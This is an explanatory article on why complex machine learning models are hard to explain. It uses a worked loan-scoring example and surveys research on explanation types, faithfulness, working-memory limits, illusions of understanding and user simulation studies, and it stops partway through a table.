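# Why complex AI models are hard to explain and hard to understand: cognitive limits and what user studies show

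## What an explanation of a model is, and how understanding is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people how a machine learning model arrives at its outputs. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. People who have to act on the results, or are affected by them, may reasonably want to know how the model produced them. An explanation can fail because of difficulties for the explainer or the recipient. The explainer, who produces the explanation or passes it on, may find no account of the model that is both true and short. The recipient, who has to understand the explanation or act on it, may be unable to hold it in mind, check it or doubt it. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of failure, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing a few terms and what each experiment counted as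 understanding.

### Models, weights and black boxes

A model is a procedure that turns inputs, called features, into a prediction. In machine learning, the numbers inside the procedure come from fitting past examples, not from a programmer. For example, a hypothetical bank scores loan applications on three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in the current job.

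score = 10 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in job

The bank lends to anyone who scores 80 or more. The numbers 2, −3 and 4 are the weights, and each is the amount the score changes when its feature rises by one. An applicant, Marta, earns 40, owes 15 and has held her job for 8 years. Her score is 10 + 80 − 45 + 32 = 77, so the bank turns her down.

Anyone can follow this with pencil and paper. If the bank keeps the formula secret and shows Marta only her application and her score, the same model becomes a black box, because she sees the input and the output but not how one leads to the other. A model can also be a black box when nothing is secret. A neural network consists of layers of small units, each of which adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Large networks have billions of weights. An engineer can print all of them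 and still not understand the model, because no single weight corresponds to income or debt the way 2 and −3 do in the bank's formula.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For a complex model, they argued, the explainer has to use a simpler approximation instead.

### The forms an explanation can take

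Showing the weights is the simplest form of explanation, and it suits Marta's bank. But Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) point out in *Rules or Weights?* that weights show which features count for more but don't directly show how to change a decision, whereas an if-then rule contains the thresholds at which the result changes.

A rule of this kind can explain Marta's refusal: reject anyone who earns 40 or less, owes 15 or more and has spent 8 years or fewer in the job. The rule has no exceptions under the formula, because nobody who fits it can score above Marta's 77, but it covers rather few people. A shorter and broader rule would be to reject anyone who earns under 45 and owes more than 12. This is easier to remember, but it is wrong about an applicant who scores 99 with earnings of 44, a debt of 13 and ten years in the job. Even with three features, the explainer has to choose between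 a shorter rule and a more accurate one.

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit for one prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used method. For a linear model like the bank's, each feature's contribution is its weight × (value − average) if the features are independent. Suppose the average applicant earns 50, owes 10 and has 5 years in the job, which makes the average score 100.

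| Feature | Marta's value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 2 | −20 |
| Debt | 15 | 10 | −3 | −15 |
| Years in job | 8 | 5 | 4 | +12 |

The contributions sum to −23, and 100 − 23 gives her 77. When a model is not linear or its features are related, each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. SHAP therefore adds the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The exact average is hard to compute for most models, so programs usually estimate it.

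Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, stresses that the result holds only after someone has decided what the model should output when some features are unknown, and that this choice matters. At Marta's bank, one such choice is whom to compare her with. If the approved applicants earn 60, owe 8 and have 6 years in the job on average, a comparison with them starts from 130 and gives contributions of −40, −21 and +8. The total is again 77, but income now counts against her twice as much, although neither Marta nor the model has changed.

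A heatmap shows an attribution as colours laid over the input, such as the pixels of a scan, the words of a sentence or the sections of a curve. On Marta's application form, the income box would be dark red, the debt box would be a paler red, and the box for years in the job would be green.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. If Marta had owed 14 instead of 15, she would have scored 80 and received the loan. An extra 1.5 of income would have had the same effect. In the table's attribution, income counts most against her, but the smallest sufficient change, in dollars, is to her debt. Both explanations are correct, but a person who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

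The last kind of explanation is a written statement of reasons, such as "We declined your application because your income is below average and your debts are high." A clerk or a language model can write such a sentence, but it may not match the calculation that produced the decision.

These forms also differ in scope. The formula is a global explanation because it describes the model's behaviour for every applicant, while the table and the counterfactual are local and concern only Marta. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also use a rejected loan as an example of a local question, and suggest that global explanations matter more for scientific understanding or detecting bias. At the invented bank, arithmetic is enough to get from one scope to the other, but with a neural network, an accurate explanation of Marta's case may not help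 at all in explaining the next applicant's.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the bank's letter had cited missed payments, Marta might well have believed it, since lenders do worry about them, but the formula contains no such feature. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

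Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. To show this, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

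They also thought perfect faithfulness was impossible, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers can still assess faithfulness only through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

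### Who explains, and to whom

The explainer may be the developer who built the model, a data scientist presenting it to colleagues, a researcher studying someone else's network, or a program that prints a SHAP table. Recipients vary more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) list a regulator who wants to understand why a particular person was denied a loan, a data scientist debugging the model, and a manager making a business decision, and they doubt that one approach would serve all three best. Marta probably gets the most from the counterfactual, but it would be of little use to an auditor who suspects that the bank treats whole groups of applicants unfairly.

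Doshi-Velez and Kim add two more differences, the time available and the recipient's expertise. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has little time to study an explanation, whereas a scientist may have hours. What the recipient already knows matters as much. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of an object falling from a table, which anyone can watch, though how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know. Psychological limits affect both the people who give explanations and the people who receive them. These limits include the small capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and the curse of knowledge, the trouble experts have imagining what it is like not to know what they know.

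### Four measures of understanding

Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the definition that a person understands something if they have one or more of the relevant abilities, which range from recognising the content to designing such a thing themselves. This definition is loose, but it fits what experimenters do, which is to pick an ability and test it. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test.

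Simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which a person correctly works out what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish two versions. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the output. For example, they might have to predict that the bank's model will reject an applicant who earns 60, owes 20 and has 2 years in the job, with a score of 78. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change would produce a different one. Here, one more unit of income is enough. Success at either is evidence, though imperfect, of a usable mental model, i.e. an internal picture of how the system behaves. A person can carry out a procedure without grasping what it is for, so some researchers add factual questions or ask for a description in the person's own words. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*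 (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests can overestimate understanding, because people may guess, or recognise an answer that they could not have produced.

Stated understanding is how well people say they understand something. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 their agreement with the sentence "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." Such items are common and easy to use. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many of them as measures of understanding, along with a few behavioural tests, such as asking people to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis.

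Reliance is what people do with a model's advice. Researchers have to measure it separately for correct and wrong advice, because accepting wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Trust is an attitude, so it can differ from reliance. A person may have more confidence in a system than is warranted (overtrust) and still overrule it, or may dislike a system and still follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and in 20 of them people made a decision, saw the advice, and then decided again. The first decision is needed because a loan officer who agrees with the model might have refused the applicant anyway, in which case the agreement is not evidence of reliance. When the officer and the model disagree at first, researchers can see whether the officer gives up a wrong answer for correct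 advice and whether the officer keeps a right answer against wrong advice. The accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of the 22 studies reported, does not distinguish these two behaviors.

Tests of error detection are similar to tests of reliance on wrong advice, except that the experimenter plants cases in which the model goes badly wrong and checks whether people correct for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. The researchers measured correction by how far a participant's own estimate was from the model's price. The bank's equivalent would be a man who earns 10 a year from part-time work, owes 20 and has been with the same firm for forty years. He scores 130 and gets his loan because the formula awards four points for each year with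 the firm, without limit.

Suppose three loan officers use the bank's model. The first has the formula on a card and predicts every score exactly. When the part-time worker applies, she calculates 130, sees the same score on the screen and approves him. Her simulation of the model is perfect, but she has relied on wrong advice. The second officer has never seen the formula and could not predict the model's scores, but he notices that the man's debt is twice his yearly income and refuses the loan. The third has read the letter to Marta about low income and high debts, and rates his own understanding 5 out of 5. The next applicant has the same income and debt as Marta but has been in the job for nine years. The third officer predicts a rejection, but the score is 81.

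Different measures of an explanation can also give different results with real participants. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People asked to predict the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. A second group judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they still answered correctly in 63% of cases with the similar meals and in 48% with the ingredient list. Yet 63% of them preferred the AI that gave the ingredient list. Only 65 people made this comparison, although the researchers report that a repetition gave the same main results. The prediction task alone would have missed the difference, and a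 preference question would have favoured the explanation with which people caught fewer errors.

A larger, more tightly controlled experiment has since compared people's stated understanding with their ability to predict an AI's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Heatmaps marked this stretch with varying correctness. Of the 51 people who had fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 could name the real rule, while nine named a wrong one and two named none, though such an abstract pattern is hard to put into words. Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps and 52.5% with heatmaps that overlapped the right stretch by only 55%, where guessing would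 give 50%. Yet 37% of the people with the less correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct ones. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then mainly among those who predicted well.

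## What psychology says about the limits of people who explain and people who listen

People also overestimate how well they understand zippers and toilets, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in the heatmap experiment is not unique to AI. Psychologists have been measuring such limits since the 1950s. Their classic experiments were mostly small and involved no machine learning models, so they cannot show that an explanation of a model will fail. But they do give reasons to expect difficulties for both the person who explains and the person who listens.

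### How much a person can hold in mind

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two kinds of experiment that repeatedly produced numbers near seven. In one, people heard a tone and had to identify it from a known set. They never confused tones in sets of two or three, seldom did in sets of four, and often did in sets of five or more. However large the set, they could reliably sort the tones into only about six classes. In the other, people repeated a list they had heard. They managed about nine binary digits, seven or eight decimal digits, or five short English words.

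Miller first supposed that one limit explained both results. Information theory measures content in bits, and one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a memory with room for 23 bits should hold two or three words, but people recalled five. The limit on memory therefore applied to the number of items and hardly at all to how much each one contained. Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group that a person has learned to treat as a unit, as a practised reader does with the letters of a word. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was a coincidence.

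Miller also described an experiment by Sidney Smith on making chunks larger. Smith tested 20 people, who could repeat about nine binary digits. He then taught them to group the digits and give each group a new name. With groups of three, for example, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so eighteen binary digits become six ordinary ones. After five or ten minutes of study, people could repeat longer strings, but the gain was smaller than expected, apparently because the renaming still took effort. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

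Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is lower, at three to five chunks. He thought people do better than this on ordinary lists because they rehearse or group the items. Researchers can prevent rehearsal by having people repeat a single word aloud while the list plays, and prevent grouping by showing too many items at once. In his example, the string "fbicbsibmirs" is twelve letters to most people but four chunks to someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

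Cowan listed at least seven rival views, including that memory fades with time instead of filling up and that every task has its own limit. He also conceded that few researchers had measured chunks directly, so most estimates rest on assumptions about what participants treated as one item. Later work supported a limit measured in chunks. Chen and Cowan (2009) taught people some words in pairs and others singly. When rehearsal was blocked, people remembered about three units, whether pairs or single words. *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) again put the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items.

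### Variables that have to be considered together

An applicant who receives a SHAP table with 20 rows can look back at it instead of memorising it, but she may still have to relate several rows at once, and having the table on the page helps less with that. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposes measuring a task's difficulty by its relational complexity, which is the number of variables a person has to relate at the same time. Judging that one debt is larger than another involves two variables, while addition involves three, the two numbers and their sum.

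This demand arises when a model's features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The invented bank's formula has no interactions, since another year in the job adds four points for every applicant, which is how the part-time worker with forty years at the same firm got his loan. Suppose the bank repairs the formula by giving only one point per year to anyone who owes 20 or more. His score falls from 130 to 10, but the value of a year in the job now depends on debt. If the bank then exempts people who earn over 50 from the lower rate, the value of a year depends on debt and income together, which is a three-way interaction.

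Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how complex an interaction people can follow. They gave 30 academics and graduate students, all experienced with this type of data, bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics such as cakes. In a two-way interaction, for instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In harder problems, further variables altered the pattern again. Participants completed a verbal description to match each graph. To vary complexity without varying the amount of reading, the researchers compared two separate two-way problems with a single three-way problem, because both have eight bars in total.

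People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. According to the University of Queensland's press release on the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants said things such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems.

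A study of thirty people solving one type of puzzle is weak evidence for a general limit on human thought. But these participants were used to reading such graphs, so most other people would probably do no better. Researchers including Xu and Franconeri (2015) have since found even lower limits, of one or two, when people have to remember features that belong to particular locations or moving objects.

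The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. A model with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible triples. The bank's three features make three pairs and one triple. Eight features make 28 pairs and 56 triples, and 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Someone who spent one minute on each pair and triple of the 20-feature model would need more than 22 hours, and would still have 4,845 sets of four to examine. A trained model may use only a few of these interactions, but the person explaining it has to find out which ones.

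### Why people don't notice the gaps

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people often think they understand a mechanism better than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A listener with this illusion may not know when to ask for more explanation. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

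Rozenblit and Keil's first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but later studies have found the same effect. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three studies with 607 people in total, whose plans they published in advance. *Understanding, fast and shallow* links the illusion to working memory, because differences between people in memory performance under cognitive load predicted how strongly they showed it.

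The illusion is much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, write that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts far more accurately. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the illusion was absent for procedures such as cooking pasta and greatly diminished for facts and film plots. This is probably because these kinds of knowledge are easy to check. Someone asked for a country's capital either can name one or can't, but a mechanism has several layers, and someone who knows the top layer may mistake it for the whole. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who understand a phenomenon as they observe it assume they also understand the mechanism underneath.

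The wording of the question may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Someone who can operate a device may therefore say yes when a researcher asks whether they know how it works. Similarly, a loan officer who says he understands the bank's model may mean that he knows which button to press and what to tell the customer. Explaining why the model refused Marta requires knowledge of its mechanism, the kind of knowledge that people overrate most. Researchers have since looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of AI systems.

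People also tend to favour explanations with few causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments that counted an explanation as simpler if it had fewer causes. Participants made simulated medical diagnoses, such as choosing between one disease that explained two symptoms and a combination of two diseases. Other things being equal, they preferred the single disease, which is sensible because two rare events seldom coincide. But they accepted the combination only when it was about four times as probable. If the single disease affects one person in 1,000, and each of the other two independently affects one in 20, then one person in 400 has both. The combination is two and a half times as likely, yet people would still tend to choose the single disease.

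Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to estimate how probable an explanation is when they lack clear information about its probability. People who receive an AI explanation usually lack that information. Marta can't judge how likely it is that low income alone led to her rejection, so she will tend to favor the explanation with one cause, even if it isn't more probable.

The preference for simple explanations has limits. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note that complex explanations often account for the data better and argue that people weigh this against simplicity. A later experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, found that the preference for simplicity was strongest when people chose between one cause and two as the explanation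 for two independent effects. It was modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and under a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation. People might therefore welcome a longer explanation if they can see that the short one doesn't fit their case.

She may not look for such a misfit, however. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed that people decide what would be acceptable and take the first option that meets this standard, rather than comparing all their options and picking the best, as economic theory assumed. Someone selling a house, for example, may settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out what every future buyer might pay. Simon called this satisficing. It is part of his broader theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people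 choose sensibly within the limits of their time, knowledge and ability to calculate.

Satisficing is often the right policy because searching takes time and effort. A recipient who reads an explanation, finds it reasonable and stops there is satisficing. This works poorly if an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In the University of Queensland release, Halford similarly warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure.

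### What experts forget about beginners

The explainer knows more about the model than the recipient does, which causes a problem called the curse of knowledge. The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral study at Stanford, whose figures circulate mainly in retellings such as The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. Newton asked people to choose a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, including "Happy Birthday", and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners recognised only 3 of 120 songs (2.5%).

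The success rate was low mostly because a rhythm contains little of the melody. The tappers' forecast is the part relevant to explainers. A tapper hears the tune in her head along with the taps, and she seems unable to imagine the taps without it. An explainer who is new to a subject may still remember what recently confused him.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long beginners would need for a complex task. In a second study, she controlled how much expertise people acquired, to rule out differences in the sort of person who becomes an expert. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions, and they resisted techniques meant to stop them from underestimating the time. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate expertise may be better at predicting how beginners will do.

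Chunking is one explanation for this. A data scientist who has read SHAP tables for years probably handles "contribution relative to the average applicant" as a single chunk. Marta has to work out who the average applicant is, what score that person gets, and why the bank is comparing her with someone who doesn't exist. The data scientist once went through the same steps but no longer notices them, so the sentence seems short to him.

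The explainer may also not know what the explanation lacks. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that scientific thinking may suffer from it too. *The Flatland Fallacy* (2019) argues that psychologists prefer theories with too few dimensions, partly because simple explanations feel like understanding and partly because complex ideas are hard to communicate. The last two papers make arguments about scientists' habits but do not measure them. If they are right, an explainer may simplify a model for the recipient and end up believing the simplified version.

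### The conflict between faithful and usable explanations

Together, these findings suggest an argument against trying to explain complex models to people at all. A faithful account of a complex model is too long for people to use, so any account they can use must leave something out, and they cannot tell what is missing.

Almost every possible model would need a long explanation to be described faithfully. Suppose a bank's model uses the answers to eight yes-or-no questions to decide whether to lend. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers, and each set leads to either a loan or a refusal, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible models. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ explanations are shorter than 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters. Even if each described a different model perfectly, they would cover fewer than one in 10⁴⁶ of the possible models.

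But a trained model is not a random pick from this collection, because training fits it to past cases, which have regularities. The bank's model might lend to anyone who answers yes to at least five of the eight questions. All eight features interact in this rule, since each answer changes the decision only when exactly four of the other seven are yes, yet one sentence states the rule exactly. The number of possible interactions is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be.

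Models also differ from the natural phenomena that scientists usually explain. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because each cause produces its effect only alongside other conditions, and nobody knows all of them. For a neural network, a full list of its weights is already a complete account, but an unusable one. Researchers have to find out for each model whether a shorter account can be as accurate.

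People can use long accounts if they can work through them in parts, because Cowan's limit applies to what a person holds in mind at one moment. Lawyers learn long statutes this way, and a loan officer with a pencil could apply a linear formula with 20 features by doing one multiplication at a time. Halford and Baker's team chose interactions for their experiment because interactions are hard to divide up like this. An officer could still calculate a score from a formula full of interactions by following the steps but, like the officer who approved the part-time worker, she might not notice if the result was wrong. The limit on usable accounts is therefore strictest when features interact and the recipient needs to understand the pattern, or when there is no time to go through the account piece by piece.

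The main objection to the argument is that a concept the recipient already holds can pack a lot of complexity into one chunk. A doctor who hears "pneumonia" can recall causes, symptoms and treatments that would fill pages. If part of a model's calculation matches such a concept, an explanation can be both short and faithful. Smith's experiment supports this, since renaming 101 as 5 loses no information. It also suggests that learning new chunks takes practice, since ten minutes of study brought modest gains and Smith reached 40 digits only after drilling himself.

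The recipient's concept also has to match what the model computes. Many loan officers think in terms of debt burden, or debt as a share of income, which turns two features into one chunk. Marta owes 15 and earns 40, so her burden is 37.5%. Someone who owes 30 and earns 80 has the same burden. If both had been in their jobs for eight years, an officer who relied on debt burden would expect the same decision for both. But the bank's original formula gives Marta a score of 77 and the other applicant 112, so the concept leads to the wrong answer here, even though it is familiar and easy to use.

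Halford, Wilson and Phillips pointed out that even when a concept fits, people can't reason about its parts while treating it as a single unit. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver can read it off a dial as one number, which frees capacity for other things. To work out how a longer distance or a shorter time would change her speed, she has to unpack the concept first. Similarly, an officer who thinks only about debt burden would have to go back to the two separate features to advise Marta on which of them to change. Chunking can therefore make an accurate explanation usable, as the objection says, but only for people who have the concept and for questions that don't require them to take it apart. A 2026 experiment on feed-ranking models tested the objection directly.

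The last step of the argument, that recipients cannot tell what is missing, is supported by the illusion of explanatory depth and the preference for few causes. It is a claim about what people notice, so it doesn't follow from the limits on memory. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source.

Yet Rozenblit and Keil's participants did lower their ratings after they tried to explain, so people can discover gaps in their understanding. Heck recommends that scientists expose their explanations to tests that could prove them wrong. A recipient can similarly test her understanding of a model if she can predict its answers to new cases and then check them. An explainer can also say how often a short rule fails. But if the bank tells its staff that the rule "reject anyone who earns under 45 and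 owes more than 12" is wrong for some applicants, they still can't tell whether the applicant in front of them is one of those. So the claim holds in a weaker form. Recipients can learn that something is missing, but to find out what, they need access to the model or help from someone who has it.

A second objection is that it doesn't matter that usable accounts leave things out, because people need an explanation for some purpose and a partial one may be enough. The person with the Bluetooth speaker, for example, doesn't need to know the physics. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be very different. He argues that science still works because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. By the same reasoning, a bank's customers may not need to understand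 its model if an independent auditor does.

This is a good reply when somebody understands the model and the explanation's purpose is clear in advance. Otherwise the explainer has to guess which omissions will matter, and Hinds's experts were poor at putting themselves in a beginner's place. Recipients may also use an explanation for a purpose it wasn't meant for. Suppose the bank correctly tells Marta that she would have got the loan if she had earned 1.5 more. This is enough to explain the refusal. But if she takes it as advice and leaves her job paying 40 for one paying 45, she loses her eight years of tenure, and her score drops from 77 to 55.

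## Experiments on whether people can predict what a model will do

If Marta changes jobs because she wrongly believes a higher income will get her the loan, she has made a wrong prediction about the bank's model. Simulation experiments collect predictions like hers from many people and compare them with what the model does. How well people predict depends on both the kind of explanation they receive and whether the model's behaviour matches an idea they already have.

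### How a simulation experiment works

A typical experiment starts with practice. Participants see a case, such as a bottle of wine described by a few measurements, predict the model's output, and then learn what the output was. In the test, they predict outputs for new cases, usually without feedback. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers give different groups different explanations or hide the explanation for some of the questions.

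People can score well in these experiments without understanding the model. If Marta's bank rejected 80% of applicants, someone who always predicted a rejection would be right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often balance the outcomes so that guessing is right 50% of the time. Participants can also use what they already know, such as that banks prefer high incomes, with or without an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had people predict a model's judgements of mushrooms, but called the two answers Type 1 and Type 2 so that participants couldn't use what they knew about how poisonous mushrooms look.

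An explanation can also give the answer away. The contributions in Marta's table add up to her score, so a participant can predict her rejection by adding them and may still not know how the bank treats anyone else. An unfaithful explanation instead limits the accuracy of participants who rely on it. In Bin Rawshan's main experiment, the explanations agreed with the model in 90% of cases, so a participant who followed them perfectly would have been right 90% of the time.

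### New concepts, long rules and repeated conditions

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make a set of rules hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand and based them on invented aliens, so participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. A typical rule matched circumstances, such as rain and a grumpy mood, with suitable foods, such as dairy or vegetables. A parallel version matched drugs to symptoms. Participants had to choose something that would satisfy the alien, check a suggestion, or say whether a change in the circumstances would change whether the suggestion was right.

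The researchers varied the length of the rule set from two lines to ten, the number of rules containing the same condition from two to five, and the number of newly defined concepts from one to five. For example, a bank's rules might first define the concept "stretched" as earning under 45 and owing more than 12, and then give different rules for stretched applicants.

Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each additional line added about one. People therefore took over 20 seconds longer with five concepts than with one, but less than 10 seconds longer with ten lines than with two. The effect of adding lines was statistically reliable in only one of the two versions. Repeating a condition added at most a second or two, which could have been due to chance.

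People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. Miller's work on chunks suggests that a name should save effort, but every question was about a different alien, so participants had no reason to learn the definitions, and a name they hadn't learned was one more thing to look up. The researchers suggest that names may also have made the rules harder to scan for the relevant condition.

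None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the changes slowed people down instead. Their ranking therefore reflects how much effort each change required. It may predict mistakes for someone at a hospital bedside who can't spend another 20 seconds, but they didn't test people under a time limit. Seven years later, Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found no significant effect on accuracy when they increased the number of weights from three to six or made a set of branching rules one level deeper.

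### Simplifying a page of charts

Many explanations are charts, and a chart also has parts that can be counted. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), worked with generalized additive models, which add up one contribution per feature:

prediction = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(years in job)

Each *f* is a curve that shows how the prediction changes with that feature. The bank's formula is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Curves can be more accurate, because an extra year in the job may matter a lot at first and hardly at all later. But showing a model with a dozen features then takes a page of graphs. The usual alternative is a linear model with only the most important features, drawn as a few bars.

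The researchers measured the load of a page in visual chunks. They divided each curve at the points where it turns from rising to falling or back, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. They then had 305 people each study one of 27 sets of charts. A straight relationship took longer to read as a separate line graph than as a marker on a bar chart. Each chunk of a curve added less time than a straight line graph did, apparently because people take in several chunks of a curve at once. The counts of these elements, together with participants' age and how much they remembered, explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

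Their program, COGAM, simplifies the page by removing the features that are least informative about the outcome, straightening the curves that are already close to a line, and smoothing the rest. It does this to different degrees, refits the model each time, and records each version's accuracy and estimated reading load so that a designer can pick one.

How much accuracy the designer has to give up to reduce the load on readers depends on the data. On two of the four datasets tested, including one of Boston house prices, some simplified versions were about as accurate as the full page of curves, with about as little load as the few bars. On another dataset, reducing the load also made the model less accurate. On the fourth, which covered house prices in Ames, the bars were already slightly more accurate than the curves.

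The final study, with 398 participants, compared the bars, a simplified page and the full page of curves for Boston house prices. Participants studied the charts for as long as they liked, knowing the charts would disappear. They then redrew some of the curves from memory and matched unlabelled charts to features. With the charts back, they answered questions such as how much the price would change if a feature rose from one value to another. The researchers turned each person's drawings into a working model and compared its predictions with the real model's. This measures a person's mental model more directly than marking answers right or wrong.

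Abdul and colleagues conclude that their method can lower cognitive load without lowering accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding load. But they deliberately tested a favourable case, choosing a version that was about as accurate as the curves with about the same load as the bars. On a dataset where accuracy and load rise together, the designer would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

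### Weights or rules

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people predict a model's output better from weights or from rules. Before running a large comparison, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud while predicting how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. The students used a list of weights and a decision tree, which arranges if-then rules as branches. One student followed a branch by checking that the alcohol was above 11 and then that the vinegar taint was below 0.56.

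The researchers identified seven strategies. The table applies them to Marta, using the bank's weights and its short rule, "reject anyone who earns under 45 and owes more than 12".

| Question | Explanation | Strategy | What someone would do in Marta's case |
|---|---|---|---|
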